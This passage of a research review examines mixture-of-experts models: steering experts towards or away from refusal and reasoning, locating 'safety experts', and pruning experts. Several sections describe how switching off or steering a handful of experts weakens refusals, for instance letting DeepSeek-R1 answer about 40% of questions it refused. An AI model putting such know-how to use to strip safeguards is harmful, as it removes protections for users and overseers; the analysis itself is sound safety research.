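The results table therefore tests the ranking more cleanly than it tests the complete method. An operator with a new kind of document could reuse the SQuAD ranking but would still have to decide how many experts to steer, and on MQuAKE that choice made a difference of up to 11 points. Fayyaz and colleagues list as a limitation that the best number may vary across models and tasks. They also claim that, for a given model and task, the chosen experts generalise consistently across all of the task's benchmarks, but this is too strong given the four falls in score.

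### Steering towards refusal

For safety steering, Fayyaz and colleagues chose experts using BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers that people have labelled for harm. They paired each harmful request with a stock refusal and with the dataset's unsafe answer, then compared which experts ran on the two answers. These answers use different words here, so the method can pick out experts that respond to the vocabulary of refusals. In Qwen3, the word "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to safe answers. Those experts may cause refusals, or they may only run while the model is writing one.

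They then forced 5 to 20 of these experts to be active, depending on the model, and tested the result on four other sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, a set from a 2023 red-teaming competition, and 60 requests from StrongREJECT combined with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). A separate classifier, Llama Guard, judged whether each response was safe.

Steering raised Qwen3's share of safe responses on the jailbreak set from 7% to 27%, or about 12 more safe responses out of 60. This is the largest safety improvement reported in the paper. Qwen3 had already scored between 98% and 100% on the other three sets, and steering brought all three to 100%.

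Most of the other results are uninformative for the same reason. In 17 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt set, at least 98% of responses were safe before steering. Only Mixtral had room to improve on every set:

| Prompt set | Mixtral before | Mixtral after |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT with jailbreak | 12 | 17 |
| Red-teaming competition | 74 | 77 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 66 | 80 |
| AdvBench | 82 | 86 |

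All four scores rose, so there is some transfer, but three rose by only 3 to 5 points. Phi-3.5-MoE improved from 93% to 97% on the jailbreak set and fell from 99% to 98% on the red-teaming set. The evidence for transfer towards refusal therefore comes mainly from Mixtral and one result on Qwen3.

The side effects were small in these tests. Every model still answered all 100 harmless requests that contained misleading verbs, such as one about how to "capture" precious moments. Fluency scores from another language model changed by at most one point. Neither test measured accuracy on difficult questions, where forcing an unsuitable expert to activate might do more damage.

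Steering away from refusal also generally carried over to new prompt sets and other languages, and it had larger effects than steering toward refusal.

### Two "cognitive experts"

SteerMoE's faithfulness settings adjust 50 to 500 experts. In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a model's reasoning by strengthening only two. Their method, RICE, is designed for models that write out their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. They tested it mainly on DeepSeek-R1, and also on Qwen3-235B.

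RICE looks for experts that tend to run at the opening marker and rarely anywhere else. It measures this with normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI):

$$\text{nPMI} = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(\text{expert} \mid \text{marker})}{p(\text{expert})}}{-\log_2 p(\text{expert and marker})}$$

Suppose a model solves 30 problems and writes 270,000 tokens. One expert runs on 27 of the 30 opening markers and on 540 tokens in total, so its rate is 0.9 at the markers and 0.002 across all tokens, a 450-fold difference. The expert and a marker occur together on one token in 10,000. The score is then $8.8 / 13.3 = 0.66$. A score of 0 would mean the expert and the marker are unrelated, and a score of 1 would mean they only occur together.

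RICE then subtracts the expert's scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively". This favours experts linked to starting a line of thought over those linked to ending or abandoning one. For mathematics in DeepSeek-R1, the two highest-scoring experts were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. Wang, Chen and colleagues call them cognitive experts, but describe the idea as hypothetical and offer no theory of why such experts should exist.

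RICE steers by multiplying these experts' gate weights by 64 whenever the router selects them. It never activates an expert that the router didn't select. In the main version, the other weights don't change, so if one expert's gate weight goes from 0.1 to 6.4, the layer's weights add up to 7.3 instead of 1.

### Did the gains in mathematics last?

Wang, Chen and colleagues used AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, to identify the maths experts. They used the same problems to choose the number of experts and the multiplier, trying 45 combinations. The chosen setting raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73.3% to 83.3%, or three more problems solved. With the same two experts, a multiplier of 4 produced the full gain, but a multiplier of 8 produced none. Such a large difference between neighbouring settings suggests a lot of noise.

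AIME 2025 is a fairer test because it wasn't used to make those choices. DeepSeek-R1 again solved three more problems, improving from 63.3% to 73.3%, and Qwen3-235B solved two more, improving from 66.7% to 73.3%. Each model answered each problem once, always choosing the most likely next token.

The researchers also sampled 16 answers per problem, which gives a steadier estimate. Almost all of the improvement disappeared:

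| Model and test | One answer, before → after | Average of 16 samples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 68.5 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 86.7 | 84.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 73.3 | 82.7 → 82.1 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that steering generalises only to a limited extent to AIME 2025 under sampling, and suggest that the randomness dilutes its effect. Chance in the single-answer results seems a simpler explanation. Changing only how the model produced answers raised unsteered Qwen3-235B's score on AIME 2025 from 66.7% to 82.7%, far more than steering changed it in either test.

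### From mathematics to science

The science questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers used it to look for cognitive experts in each science as well as to test the ones found in mathematics. Maths and physics led to the same two experts, so they share a row in these results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Experts chosen on | Maths (AIME 2024) | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
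|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.3 | 91.9 | 49.5 | 79.0 |
| Maths or physics | 83.3 | 89.5 | 50.4 | 79.0 |
| Chemistry | 80.0 | 95.4 | 52.7 | 68.4 |
| Biology | 73.3 | 93.0 | 47.3 | 73.9 |

The gain in mathematics did not carry over to science. When the maths experts were strengthened, accuracy fell by 2.4 points in physics, rose by 0.9 in chemistry and stayed the same in biology. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that average accuracy over the four subjects rose from 73.4% to 75.6%, but the whole increase comes from the maths problems they had tuned the method on. The average for the three sciences fell from 73.5% to 73.0%.

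Choosing experts within a subject did not reliably help that subject either. Steering with the experts chosen on physics lowered the physics score, and steering with those chosen on biology lowered the biology score by 5.1 points. The chemistry experts improved chemistry, but they improved physics slightly more and lowered biology by 10.6 points. That last drop seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that there is no evidence of harmful side effects in other domains. General instruction-following did not decline in a small test of 50 queries, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% without steering and 92% with the maths experts.

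Transfer also depended on how the researchers changed the gate weights. When they strengthened the same two experts but then rescaled the weights to add up to one, DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3% on AIME 2025, the same as without steering. Its chemistry score rose to 52.7%, while its biology score fell to 68.4%. Steering may therefore fail to transfer because of how researchers apply it, even if the expert does the same job on both kinds of text.

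In DeepSeek-R1, at least, the lists themselves overlap to some extent. Both maths experts appear in chemistry's top five, though neither appears in biology's. In Qwen3-235B, the pair that the researchers strengthened for mathematics appears in none of the three science lists. (One appendix table gives Qwen3-235B the same maths experts as DeepSeek-R1, including number 182. This must be a mistake, because Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer.)

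Do and colleagues argue that RICE's thinking experts vary substantially between samples and domains, and that researchers have to repeat the procedure for each dataset. They were promoting a rival method, but RICE's own science results support them. The rival method finds experts that favour the tokens most important to a domain, then raises their router weights. Tripling the weight of one such expert improved maths scores by 3% to 45% in all ten models they tried. They chose the expert using maths questions from MMLU-Pro, without the answers, and measured the gain on the same benchmark, so this result does not show that the steering transfers to other datasets.

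### Experts linked to planning and checking

*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) later used SteerMoE's rule to make reasoning shorter. The researchers first divided Qwen3-30B-A3B's written reasoning into short segments, and a language model labelled each one as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. For each behaviour, they listed the ten experts in a layer whose use rose most above their average on a given dataset. They did this for six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense.

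In the layer with the most consistent associations, the lists from two datasets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.511, or between six and seven shared experts out of ten. Shuffling the behaviour labels reduced this to 0.202, or between three and four shared experts. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten experts were on every dataset's list.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng then used lists of experts from one dataset to recognise behaviours in another. They ranked the new segments by how often the listed experts ran, and measured success with AUC, the chance that a random segment showing the behaviour ranks above a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.768, with 0.863 for reflection but only 0.631 for execution. Ignoring each segment's first five tokens reduced the average to about 0.72, so the signal doesn't depend only on openings such as "Wait".

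They also trained a classifier to predict behaviours from expert use. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.701 on new reasoning from the same dataset and 0.561 on other domains. Always guessing the most common behaviour would score 0.096. The link between experts and behaviours clearly carries over to other domains, though it is weaker there.

The researchers steered experts linked to planning, reflection or restatement in four models on four benchmarks. The number of generated tokens fell in all 16 cases, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Steering the same number of randomly chosen experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases, so the reduction depended on which experts the researchers chose.

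They also tuned the method on development questions separate from the test questions, which avoids the doubt about SteerMoE's grid search. However, they chose the experts and their number separately for each benchmark, so the savings show that steering carries over to new questions from the same benchmark. To test transfer between benchmarks, they could, for example, steer the experts chosen for the MATH500 competition problems on GPQA Diamond.

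## Do the same experts carry refusals when the topic or the system prompt changes?

Several research groups have looked for safety experts, which the router selects more often on harmful requests or refusals than on harmless requests. Developers would know which parts of a model to protect if the same few experts carried refusals across topics as different as fraud and medicine, and across the system prompts that operators often add with their own rules. Otherwise, a list of experts made in one setting could miss the ones that matter in another.

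### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small, stable set of experts carries refusals. It separates detecting that a request is harmful from refusing it. A model could recognise a harmful request and answer anyway.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports this distinction with evidence from dense models. At the last token of an instruction, the models' internal vectors clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the formatting tokens that follow it, they clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always agree closely. Pushing a model along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart.

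Lai and colleagues looked for one group of experts that detects harmful subjects and another that controls refusal. They collected plain harmful requests from existing safety benchmarks, along with jailbreak versions of them, and listed the experts that ran most often on each set. They assigned experts on both lists to the detection group, because the harmful subject is present in both sets. Experts only on the plain-request list became the control group, because the models refuse plain requests more often.

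The lists alone don't justify either label. An expert may be on both lists because it runs on nearly everything, like those in the "standing committee" that Wang, Xu and colleagues found across exam subjects. Lai and colleagues also recorded routing on harmless requests and found that it resembled routing on plain harmful ones, but they did not remove the experts that both kinds of request used from either group. The control group could therefore include experts for plainly worded text, which run less often when a jailbreak adds unusual framing. It could also include experts that help write the words of a refusal, because the counts cover the model's reply.

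The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each expert in the detection group to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. These classifiers consistently outperformed ones trained on randomly chosen nearby experts. The detection experts' outputs therefore contain information about harm, though the test can't show whether the rest of the model uses that information when it refuses requests.

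For the control group, they switched the experts off and measured how often each model refused harmful requests. The last column gives the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts with every expert present:

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Refusals of jailbreak prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6 | 71.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
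| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8 | 51.2 | 47.0 |

A fall of about 20 points is large for so few experts, and Lai and colleagues conclude that safety depends disproportionately on them. But each model still refused about three-quarters as often as before, so most refusals did not depend on the control group. The June 2025 version of the paper also does not compare this fall with the effect of switching off the same number of random experts, which would show how much of it is specific to the chosen ones.

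The definition of the control group also makes it harder to argue that safety experts are stable. Experts in this group must be among the most used on plain harmful requests but not among the most used on the jailbreak versions, so their heavy use does not carry over to at least one new context. Lai and colleagues also say that activation patterns vary notably across input distributions.

### What resampling does and does not test

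Lai and colleagues base their claim of stability on resampling. They draw many random subsets from one collection of prompts, list the most-used experts in each subset, and keep only the experts on every list. This removes experts near the cut-off, which might make one list by luck and miss the next.

Resampling seems to improve the choice of experts. Without it, the researchers found 15 control experts in Qwen3, and switching them off lowered the refusal rate by 7 points. Switching off the 12 experts found with resampling lowered it by 22 points.

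They call the result a "distribution-independent" set of experts, which is too strong. Resampling varies the sample but not the context. Suppose a collection covers ten topics equally, and an expert runs on 50% of the tokens in fraud requests and 5% of the tokens in all the others. Its average is

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 9.5\%$$

If Qwen3 routed evenly, each expert would get 6.25%, so this expert is used more than average. Any large random subset will contain about the same share of fraud requests, so the expert would look stable however many subsets the researchers drew, even though its use is below average on the other nine topics.

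The same applies to system prompts, because if no request in a collection has one, no request in any subset will either. A test of stability across contexts would rank experts separately on each topic and under each of several system prompts, and keep only those that rank highly every time.

### Refusals on one topic in DeepSeek-R1

Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, studied a narrower kind of refusal: DeepSeek-R1's refusal to discuss some politically sensitive events. They wrote 756 questions from one template, each asking what happened at a certain time and place. They then compared R1's use of its experts on the questions it refused with its use on the rest, and picked out ten of its 14,848 routed experts.

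With those ten experts switched off, R1 answered about 40% of the questions it had previously refused, compared with about 9% when ten random experts were switched off. This comparison, which the SAFEx switching-off experiment lacked, shows that the choice of experts mattered. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversation tasks, did not fall overall.

The effect also carried over to new wording. On 1,360 prompts that did not come from the template, R1 answered 52% of those it had refused before. Dahlke and colleagues take this as confirmation that the experts correspond to the general concept of refusal.

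The 1,360 prompts come from a collection of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and the clearest group of refusals in the template questions concerned places and events in China. The two sets differ in wording but have much the same subject, so they can't show whether the same experts carry refusals on other topics. R1 might, for example, use other experts to refuse a request for help with fraud.

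The researchers also made the ten experts run on every token. R1 then refused about 10% of the questions it had previously answered without visible reasoning, and 3.6% of those it had answered after reasoning. About 3% of the original refusals became answers. So these experts can push R1 towards refusing, but only weakly.

Because topic and refusal overlap in these questions, the ten experts may respond partly to China as a subject. *RASET* (2026) added a prefix that induced refusals of harmless coding and translation requests. The prefix left 7.0 to 7.7 of the top eight experts the same, whereas switching between coding and translation left only 2.9 the same. If routing follows topic this closely, comparing refused questions on one topic with answered questions on another will tend to find experts for the topic.

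Switching off an expert that responds to the topic could still reduce refusals. If R1 refuses because it recognises a sensitive place, weakening that recognition would remove the trigger without changing the mechanism that produces the refusal. R1 also refuses some questions about the Berlin Wall, which suggests that a Chinese place isn't the only trigger. Comparing refused and answered questions about the same place would better show whether an expert responds to the topic or helps produce the refusal.

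### Adding a system prompt

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE with no system prompt, with a short one instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer one containing general safety guidelines.

The researchers wanted to locate the refusal signal, the internal information that leads the model to refuse, within a layer. A layer's output combines what it received from earlier layers with the contributions of its own attention stage and experts. The researchers compared intervening on this whole output with intervening on the experts' outputs alone. If the expert-level interventions weakened refusals almost as much, most of the signal would be available in the experts.

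Marbut and colleagues define recovery as the share of harmful requests that the model answers after an expert-level intervention, divided by the share it answers after a full-layer intervention. When both interventions acted at the same layer, they report an average recovery of 76% with no system prompt and 46% with a safety prompt, though the individual results in their table average about 49% for the latter. They infer that a safety prompt shifts more of the control over refusals outside the experts.

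However, this measure flatters an intervention on a model that already answers many harmful requests. With no system prompt, OLMoE answered 64% of them before any intervention and 90% after the full-layer one. An intervention that did nothing would score 64/90, or 71%. Let $a_0$ be the share that the model answers before any intervention, and $a_{\text{expert}}$ and $a_{\text{layer}}$ the shares after each kind. A measure that gives zero for no effect is

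$$\text{adjusted recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{expert}} - a_0}{a_{\text{layer}} - a_0}$$

This table averages the paper's two expert-level interventions at the same layer, one using a single expert and the other using all the selected experts:

| Model | System prompt | Answered before intervention (%) | Recovery (%) | Adjusted recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 10 | 78 | 75 |
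| GPT-OSS-20B | Short | 0 | 62 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Long | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 46 | 59 | 17 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Short | 8 | 20 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Long | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | None | 64 | 93 | 74 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Short | 35 | 81 | 70 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Long | 52 | 89 | 75 |

The adjusted average falls from about 55% with no system prompt to about 41% with a safety prompt, a drop half the size of the original gap. Most of this drop comes from GPT-OSS. OLMoE hardly changes, and Mixtral's experts recover little even with no system prompt.

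Recovery may have fallen in GPT-OSS because its answers broke down, rather than because its refusals survived. Recovery counts only substantive answers, so a broken answer lowers it as much as a refusal does. A language model sorted the replies into refusals, substantive answers and replies that were neither. Across the three settings, the single-expert intervention at this layer left GPT-OSS refusing only 3% of requests. Another 59% of its replies neither refused nor answered, and some of these were incoherent. The settings are of equal size, so at most about a tenth of the replies under the long safety prompt can have been refusals.

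Mixtral refused 80% of requests before any intervention, and still refused 48% after one expert-level intervention and 68% after the other. This supports the view that much of Mixtral's refusal signal lies outside the experts at that layer, but it is only slight evidence that the system prompt is the reason.

Marbut and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS without its usual reasoning stage, so its refusals might depend on different parts of the model in ordinary use.

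When the expert-level interventions could also act at other layers, average recovery rose to 78% across all settings, and the effect of the system prompt became less predictable. The researchers' choice of expert from their routing list is more direct evidence about transfer. It often changed with the system prompt, although the full-layer intervention worked best at the same layer of each model in all three prompt settings. In GPT-OSS and Mixtral, the chosen expert was different in each setting. In OLMoE, it was the same under both safety prompts but different with no system prompt.

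Some of these changes could be noise, because the final comparison between candidates used only 25 requests. Even so, the selected layer varied less than the selected expert. In all three models, the most influential expert found without a system prompt differed from the one selected under either safety prompt.

### Does routing identify the experts that matter?

Marbut and colleagues then tested whether routing counts can be used to find influential experts. They took the experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless requests, intervened through each one, and compared the effects with those of randomly chosen experts outside that group.

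GPT-OSS was the only model in which the experts picked by routing did significantly better than random experts. With no system prompt, it answered an average of 32% of harmful requests after interventions through the experts picked by routing, compared with 12% for random experts. With the long safety prompt, the figures were 19% and 13%, so the advantage carried over but shrank from 20 points to 6. OLMoE showed no significant advantage under any prompt. In Mixtral, random experts had a larger average effect under both safety prompts.

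*SAFEx* also tested Mixtral and found that switching off two experts lowered its refusal rate by almost 20 percentage points. The lack of a comparison with random experts matters most for Mixtral, because switching off any of its few large experts could do general damage. Marbut and colleagues used a different intervention, so their result doesn't show what switching off random experts would do.

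They also found a problem with their own method of counting only the router's first choice for each token. GPT-OSS selects four experts per token, and on average the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. If an expert came second on every harmless token and first on every harmful one, its share of first choices would rise from 0% to 100%, and it would look like a perfect safety expert even though it runs on every token and contributes almost the same amount each time.

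When Marbut and colleagues counted all the selected experts, the difference between harmful and harmless requests appeared much less concentrated. They measured concentration with entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference and higher when more experts share it. Averaged over the three prompt settings, entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.04 in GPT-OSS and from 2.05 to 2.95 in OLMoE. It stayed at about 3.2 in Mixtral, where the difference was already spread out.

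The same doubt may apply to SAFEx. Lai and colleagues' formula for an expert's use assigns each token to exactly one expert, although Qwen3 selects eight. If their counts follow the formula, some control experts may have dropped from first to a lower rank on jailbreak prompts but still been among the eight selected.

### Learned refusals and prompted refusals

Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusals follow two pathways, with those learned in training depending on the experts and those required by a system prompt depending on attention. The idea draws on earlier research into how language models recall facts, which found that feed-forward layers store information from training and attention retrieves information from the text, including any system prompt.

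If this is right, a safety measure based on experts would cover refusals the model learned in training better than refusals that come from rules an operator adds. It might look reliable in tests without a system prompt but miss much of what controls refusals in a deployed product.

Nobody has tested this directly. Marbut and colleagues say that a test would have to isolate attention's contribution to refusals, as they did for the experts. The shortfall in expert-level recovery is not a substitute, because the part of a layer's output that bypasses its experts also includes everything from earlier layers, including what their experts produced. The attention and expert pathways are also unlikely to be fully separate, because a system prompt could also cause refusals by changing which experts run or what they produce.

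### How defenders of safety experts can reply

Defenders can say that Marbut and colleagues looked for the wrong experts. They counted routing at the last five tokens of each request, before the model began to reply, which they acknowledge may pick out experts that detect harm. Experts that shape the reply might have more influence over refusals. Lai and colleagues also counted routing during the reply, so their control group is a better candidate for the experts that carry refusals.

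This objection is fair, but counting experts during the reply is more likely to pick up ones that respond to the wording of a refusal, a problem that also affects Fayyaz and colleagues' safety steering. To find experts that determine whether the model refuses, researchers would need to count them before a refusal and an answer diverge.

Defenders can also argue that models with only a few large experts may have no room for safety specialists. In DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer, switching off the chosen ten changed over four times as many refusals as switching off ten random ones. The results from Mixtral, with eight experts per layer, and GPT-OSS, with 32, also fit this explanation. OLMoE, with 64, doesn't fit it, but it refuses so few harmful requests that it may be a poor model for studying refusals.

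The published version of *SAFEx* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that small trained updates to the control group of experts improved refusals under adversarial prompts without retraining the whole model. These experts were identified using plain requests, so the result is useful evidence that a defence can transfer to prompts designed to get around refusals. It is weaker evidence that the experts already had a stable role, because training can give an expert a new one. Training the same number of randomly chosen experts would show how much the choice of experts contributed.

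Finally, defenders can accept that safety experts vary with context and still treat them as a weakness to repair. Lai and colleagues name more redundant routing as a goal for future research, and *MESA*, a method presented at ICML 2026, spreads safety over more experts so that refusals depend less on any few. This strategy requires a much weaker assumption than protecting a fixed list does, namely that some experts matter too much in some contexts, even if they are different experts each time.

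## How does pruning choose experts, and why does the calibration text matter?

Pruning methods often delete a quarter or half of a model's experts, so they must score every expert on the calibration text. The list of experts to remove, called the pruning mask, depends on both the scoring rule and the calibration text.

### Counting how often each expert runs

The simplest rule counts the tokens for which the router selects an expert. If $X_i$ is the set of calibration tokens that expert $i$ processes, its score is

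$$S_i^{\text{frequency}} = |X_i|$$

Counting how often the router picks each expert takes little compute, but it treats every use as equally important. In *Not All Experts are Equal*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that pruning by frequency could do worse than pruning at random. They deleted two of the eight experts in every layer of Mixtral-8x7B and averaged accuracy over eight standard tests. The full model scored 67.6%, a randomly pruned copy 63.0%, and a copy pruned by frequency 60.8%. Mixtral's router spreads most kinds of text fairly evenly over its experts, so small differences in frequency probably carry little information about which experts matter.

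### Trying every combination

Lu and colleagues' own method doesn't score experts one at a time. It records each layer's inputs and outputs on the calibration text, then tries every possible set of experts to keep. If $y(h)$ is the full layer's output and $y_C(h)$ is the output with only the experts in set $C$, the method chooses the set with the smallest total squared difference:

$$\min_C \sum_h \lVert y_C(h) - y(h) \rVert^2$$

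There are 28 ways to keep six experts out of eight, and the search took about half an hour for the whole model. The pruned model scored 64.2% on the eight tests, better than choosing experts at random or by frequency. The search accounts for rerouting and can detect when two experts can replace each other. But it is impractical for models with many experts per layer, since there are about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ ways to keep 64 experts out of 128.

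For their general tests, Lu and colleagues calibrated on C4, the web-text dataset. They then compared it with MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested the pruned models on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. The full model solved 58.6% of them:

| Calibration text | GSM8K, two of eight experts deleted | GSM8K, four of eight experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None (random deletion) | 36.4 | 0.7 |
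| C4 | 41.0 | 24.9 |
| MATH | 51.3 | 37.1 |

Changing only the calibration text made a difference of 10 to 12 points. It also changed the masks. When the search kept six experts per layer, it chose the same six with both texts in only four of Mixtral's 32 layers, and random choice would match in about one. This comparison is strict because it counts masks that differ by a single expert as different.

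Further training on maths problems mostly closed the gap. The C4 and MATH versions with six experts per layer then both scored 79.5% on GSM8K, compared with about 81% for the full model after the same training. The choice of calibration text may therefore matter less to an operator who can retrain the pruned model.

The search can also fit the calibration text too closely. Lu and colleagues tried choosing each layer's experts after pruning the earlier layers, so that each choice could account for the changes already made. With half the experts removed, average accuracy on the eight tests was 57.5%, compared with 59.6% when they searched each layer separately. They suggest the search may have overfit the small calibration set.

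### Measuring what each use contributes

Models with many experts need a rule that scores each expert separately. One such rule is expert activation norm (EAN), which Lasby and colleagues take from Jaiswal and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 16 pruning criteria, where it performed best. EAN adds up the size of an expert's outputs:

$$S_i^{\text{EAN}} = \sum_{h \in X_i} \lVert E_i(h) \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of the output vector. EAN ignores the gate weight, so a large output counts in full even if the router gives it almost no weight. Because the score is a total rather than an average, it also favours experts that run often.

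REAP, Lasby and colleagues' method, includes the gate weight and takes an average over the tokens that use the expert:

$$S_i^{\text{REAP}} = \frac{1}{|X_i|} \sum_{h \in X_i} g_i(h)\, \lVert E_i(h) \rVert$$

When expert $r$ replaces a pruned expert $j$, its gate weight $g'_r$ is at most $g_j$, because the router had ranked it lower. The error from the substitution therefore has an upper limit:

$$\lVert g_j E_j - g'_r E_r \rVert \le g_j \left( \lVert E_j \rVert + \lVert E_r \rVert \right)$$

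The replacement expert varies from token to token, so REAP scores only the part of the error that belongs to the pruned expert, $g_j \lVert E_j \rVert$. A low gate weight also bounds the part that depends on the replacement. But the true error can be far below this bound if the replacement returns nearly the same vector as the pruned expert. Lu and colleagues' search can detect this redundancy, but REAP can't.

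The choice between a total and an average can reverse a decision. Suppose the router selects expert A on 10% of the calibration tokens and expert B on 0.5%. Call the gate weight times the output size an expert's contribution, and suppose it averages 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B:

| Expert | Uses per 1,000 tokens | Average contribution per use (REAP score) | Total contribution per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
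| A | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |

A rule that adds up each expert's contributions removes B, while REAP removes A. If contribution fairly measures damage, removing A does four times as much damage on the calibration text as removing B, so the total is the better guide for an operator whose future text has the same mix as the calibration text.

REAP's choice is better if B runs often enough on new text. If nothing else changes, the two experts matter equally when B runs on 2% of tokens, because $2\% \times 1.0 = 10\% \times 0.2$. An expert that runs on 0.5% of web tokens could easily exceed 2% on computer code. Lasby and colleagues chose the average to protect such specialists. Their choice also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that averaged scores agree better across web text, code and mathematics than totals do.

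### Experts that the calibration text never activates

Averaging can protect an expert that runs rarely, but not one that never runs. Frequency and EAN both give such an expert a score of zero. In Lu and colleagues' search, deleting it changes none of the recorded outputs, so nothing in the search favors keeping it.

If the router never selects an expert on the calibration text, REAP's formula divides zero by zero, and Lasby and colleagues' paper doesn't specify what score the expert should get. A program that starts every score at zero would delete the expert first. A program could instead keep every unmeasured expert, but it would then have to delete others that had shown some use. Either policy is a guess, because the calibration text contains no example of what the expert does.

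A milder version of the problem affects experts that run on only a few calibration tokens. For models of up to 110 billion parameters, Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 calibration samples of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. If routing were even, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process about 131,000 of those tokens. An expert that runs on one token in 100,000 would process only 21, possibly all from the same document.

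More varied calibration text is a more direct remedy than running every expert on every token regardless of the router's choice. HC-SMoE, which merges similar experts instead of deleting them, runs every expert this way to measure how alike they are. But an expert's output on tokens the router would never send it may be a poor guide to its output on the tokens it normally handles. HC-SMoE also weights experts by frequency when it merges them, so an expert the router never chose adds nothing to the merged version.

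### How much REAP preserves

Mike Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on seven models with 21 billion to about a trillion parameters. They deleted 25% or 50% of the experts in each layer without further training. Lasby did the work during an internship at Cerebras, an AI chip company that publishes the pruned models.

For the smaller models in this table, the calibration text consisted of programming instructions and answers. For the two largest, it also included tool calls and records of models fixing software. The code columns average two kinds of coding benchmark, and the multiple-choice columns average eight tests of knowledge, reading and common sense:

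| Model | Code: full | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | Multiple choice: full | 25% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 52.3 | 51.2 | 44.1 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 29.6 | 26.3 | 16.5 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 52.2 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
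| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Lasby and colleagues describe the coding results of the two largest models as near-lossless, which is fair. The scoring rule contributed a great deal to these results. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 1.0% on code when half its experts were deleted by frequency instead of by REAP.

Deleting half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts lowered its code score by less than 2 points but its multiple-choice score by about 22. Scores can also drop sharply on tasks closer to the calibration text. Kimi-K2's calibration text included tool calls, yet deleting half its experts cut its score on multi-turn tool use from 35.5% to 16.4%.

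The researchers pruned separate copies of the models for maths and creative writing, using maths problems as calibration text for one and stories for the other. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 85.7% on maths, down from 88.7%, and 71.8% on writing, down from 81.1%. These are good results for pruning towards a known task, but they don't show that a single pruned model can do all three tasks.

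### Web text in place of code

Lasby and colleagues also calibrated three models on C4 and gave them the same coding tests. These are the results for REAP:

| Model | Experts deleted | Calibrated on code | Calibrated on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 54.1 | 21.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 25% | 51.2 | 13.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 50% | 44.1 | 0.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 26.3 | 23.0 |
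| Mixtral-8x7B | 50% | 16.5 | 7.1 |

Other rules did even worse on Qwen3. With a quarter of the experts deleted by frequency or EAN, the model scored about 55% after calibration on code and zero after calibration on C4. With REAP, it kept most of the ability in that setting, as we would expect if averaging protects specialists. But ERNIE's score fell to about 13% under all three rules, so averaging does not reliably protect them.

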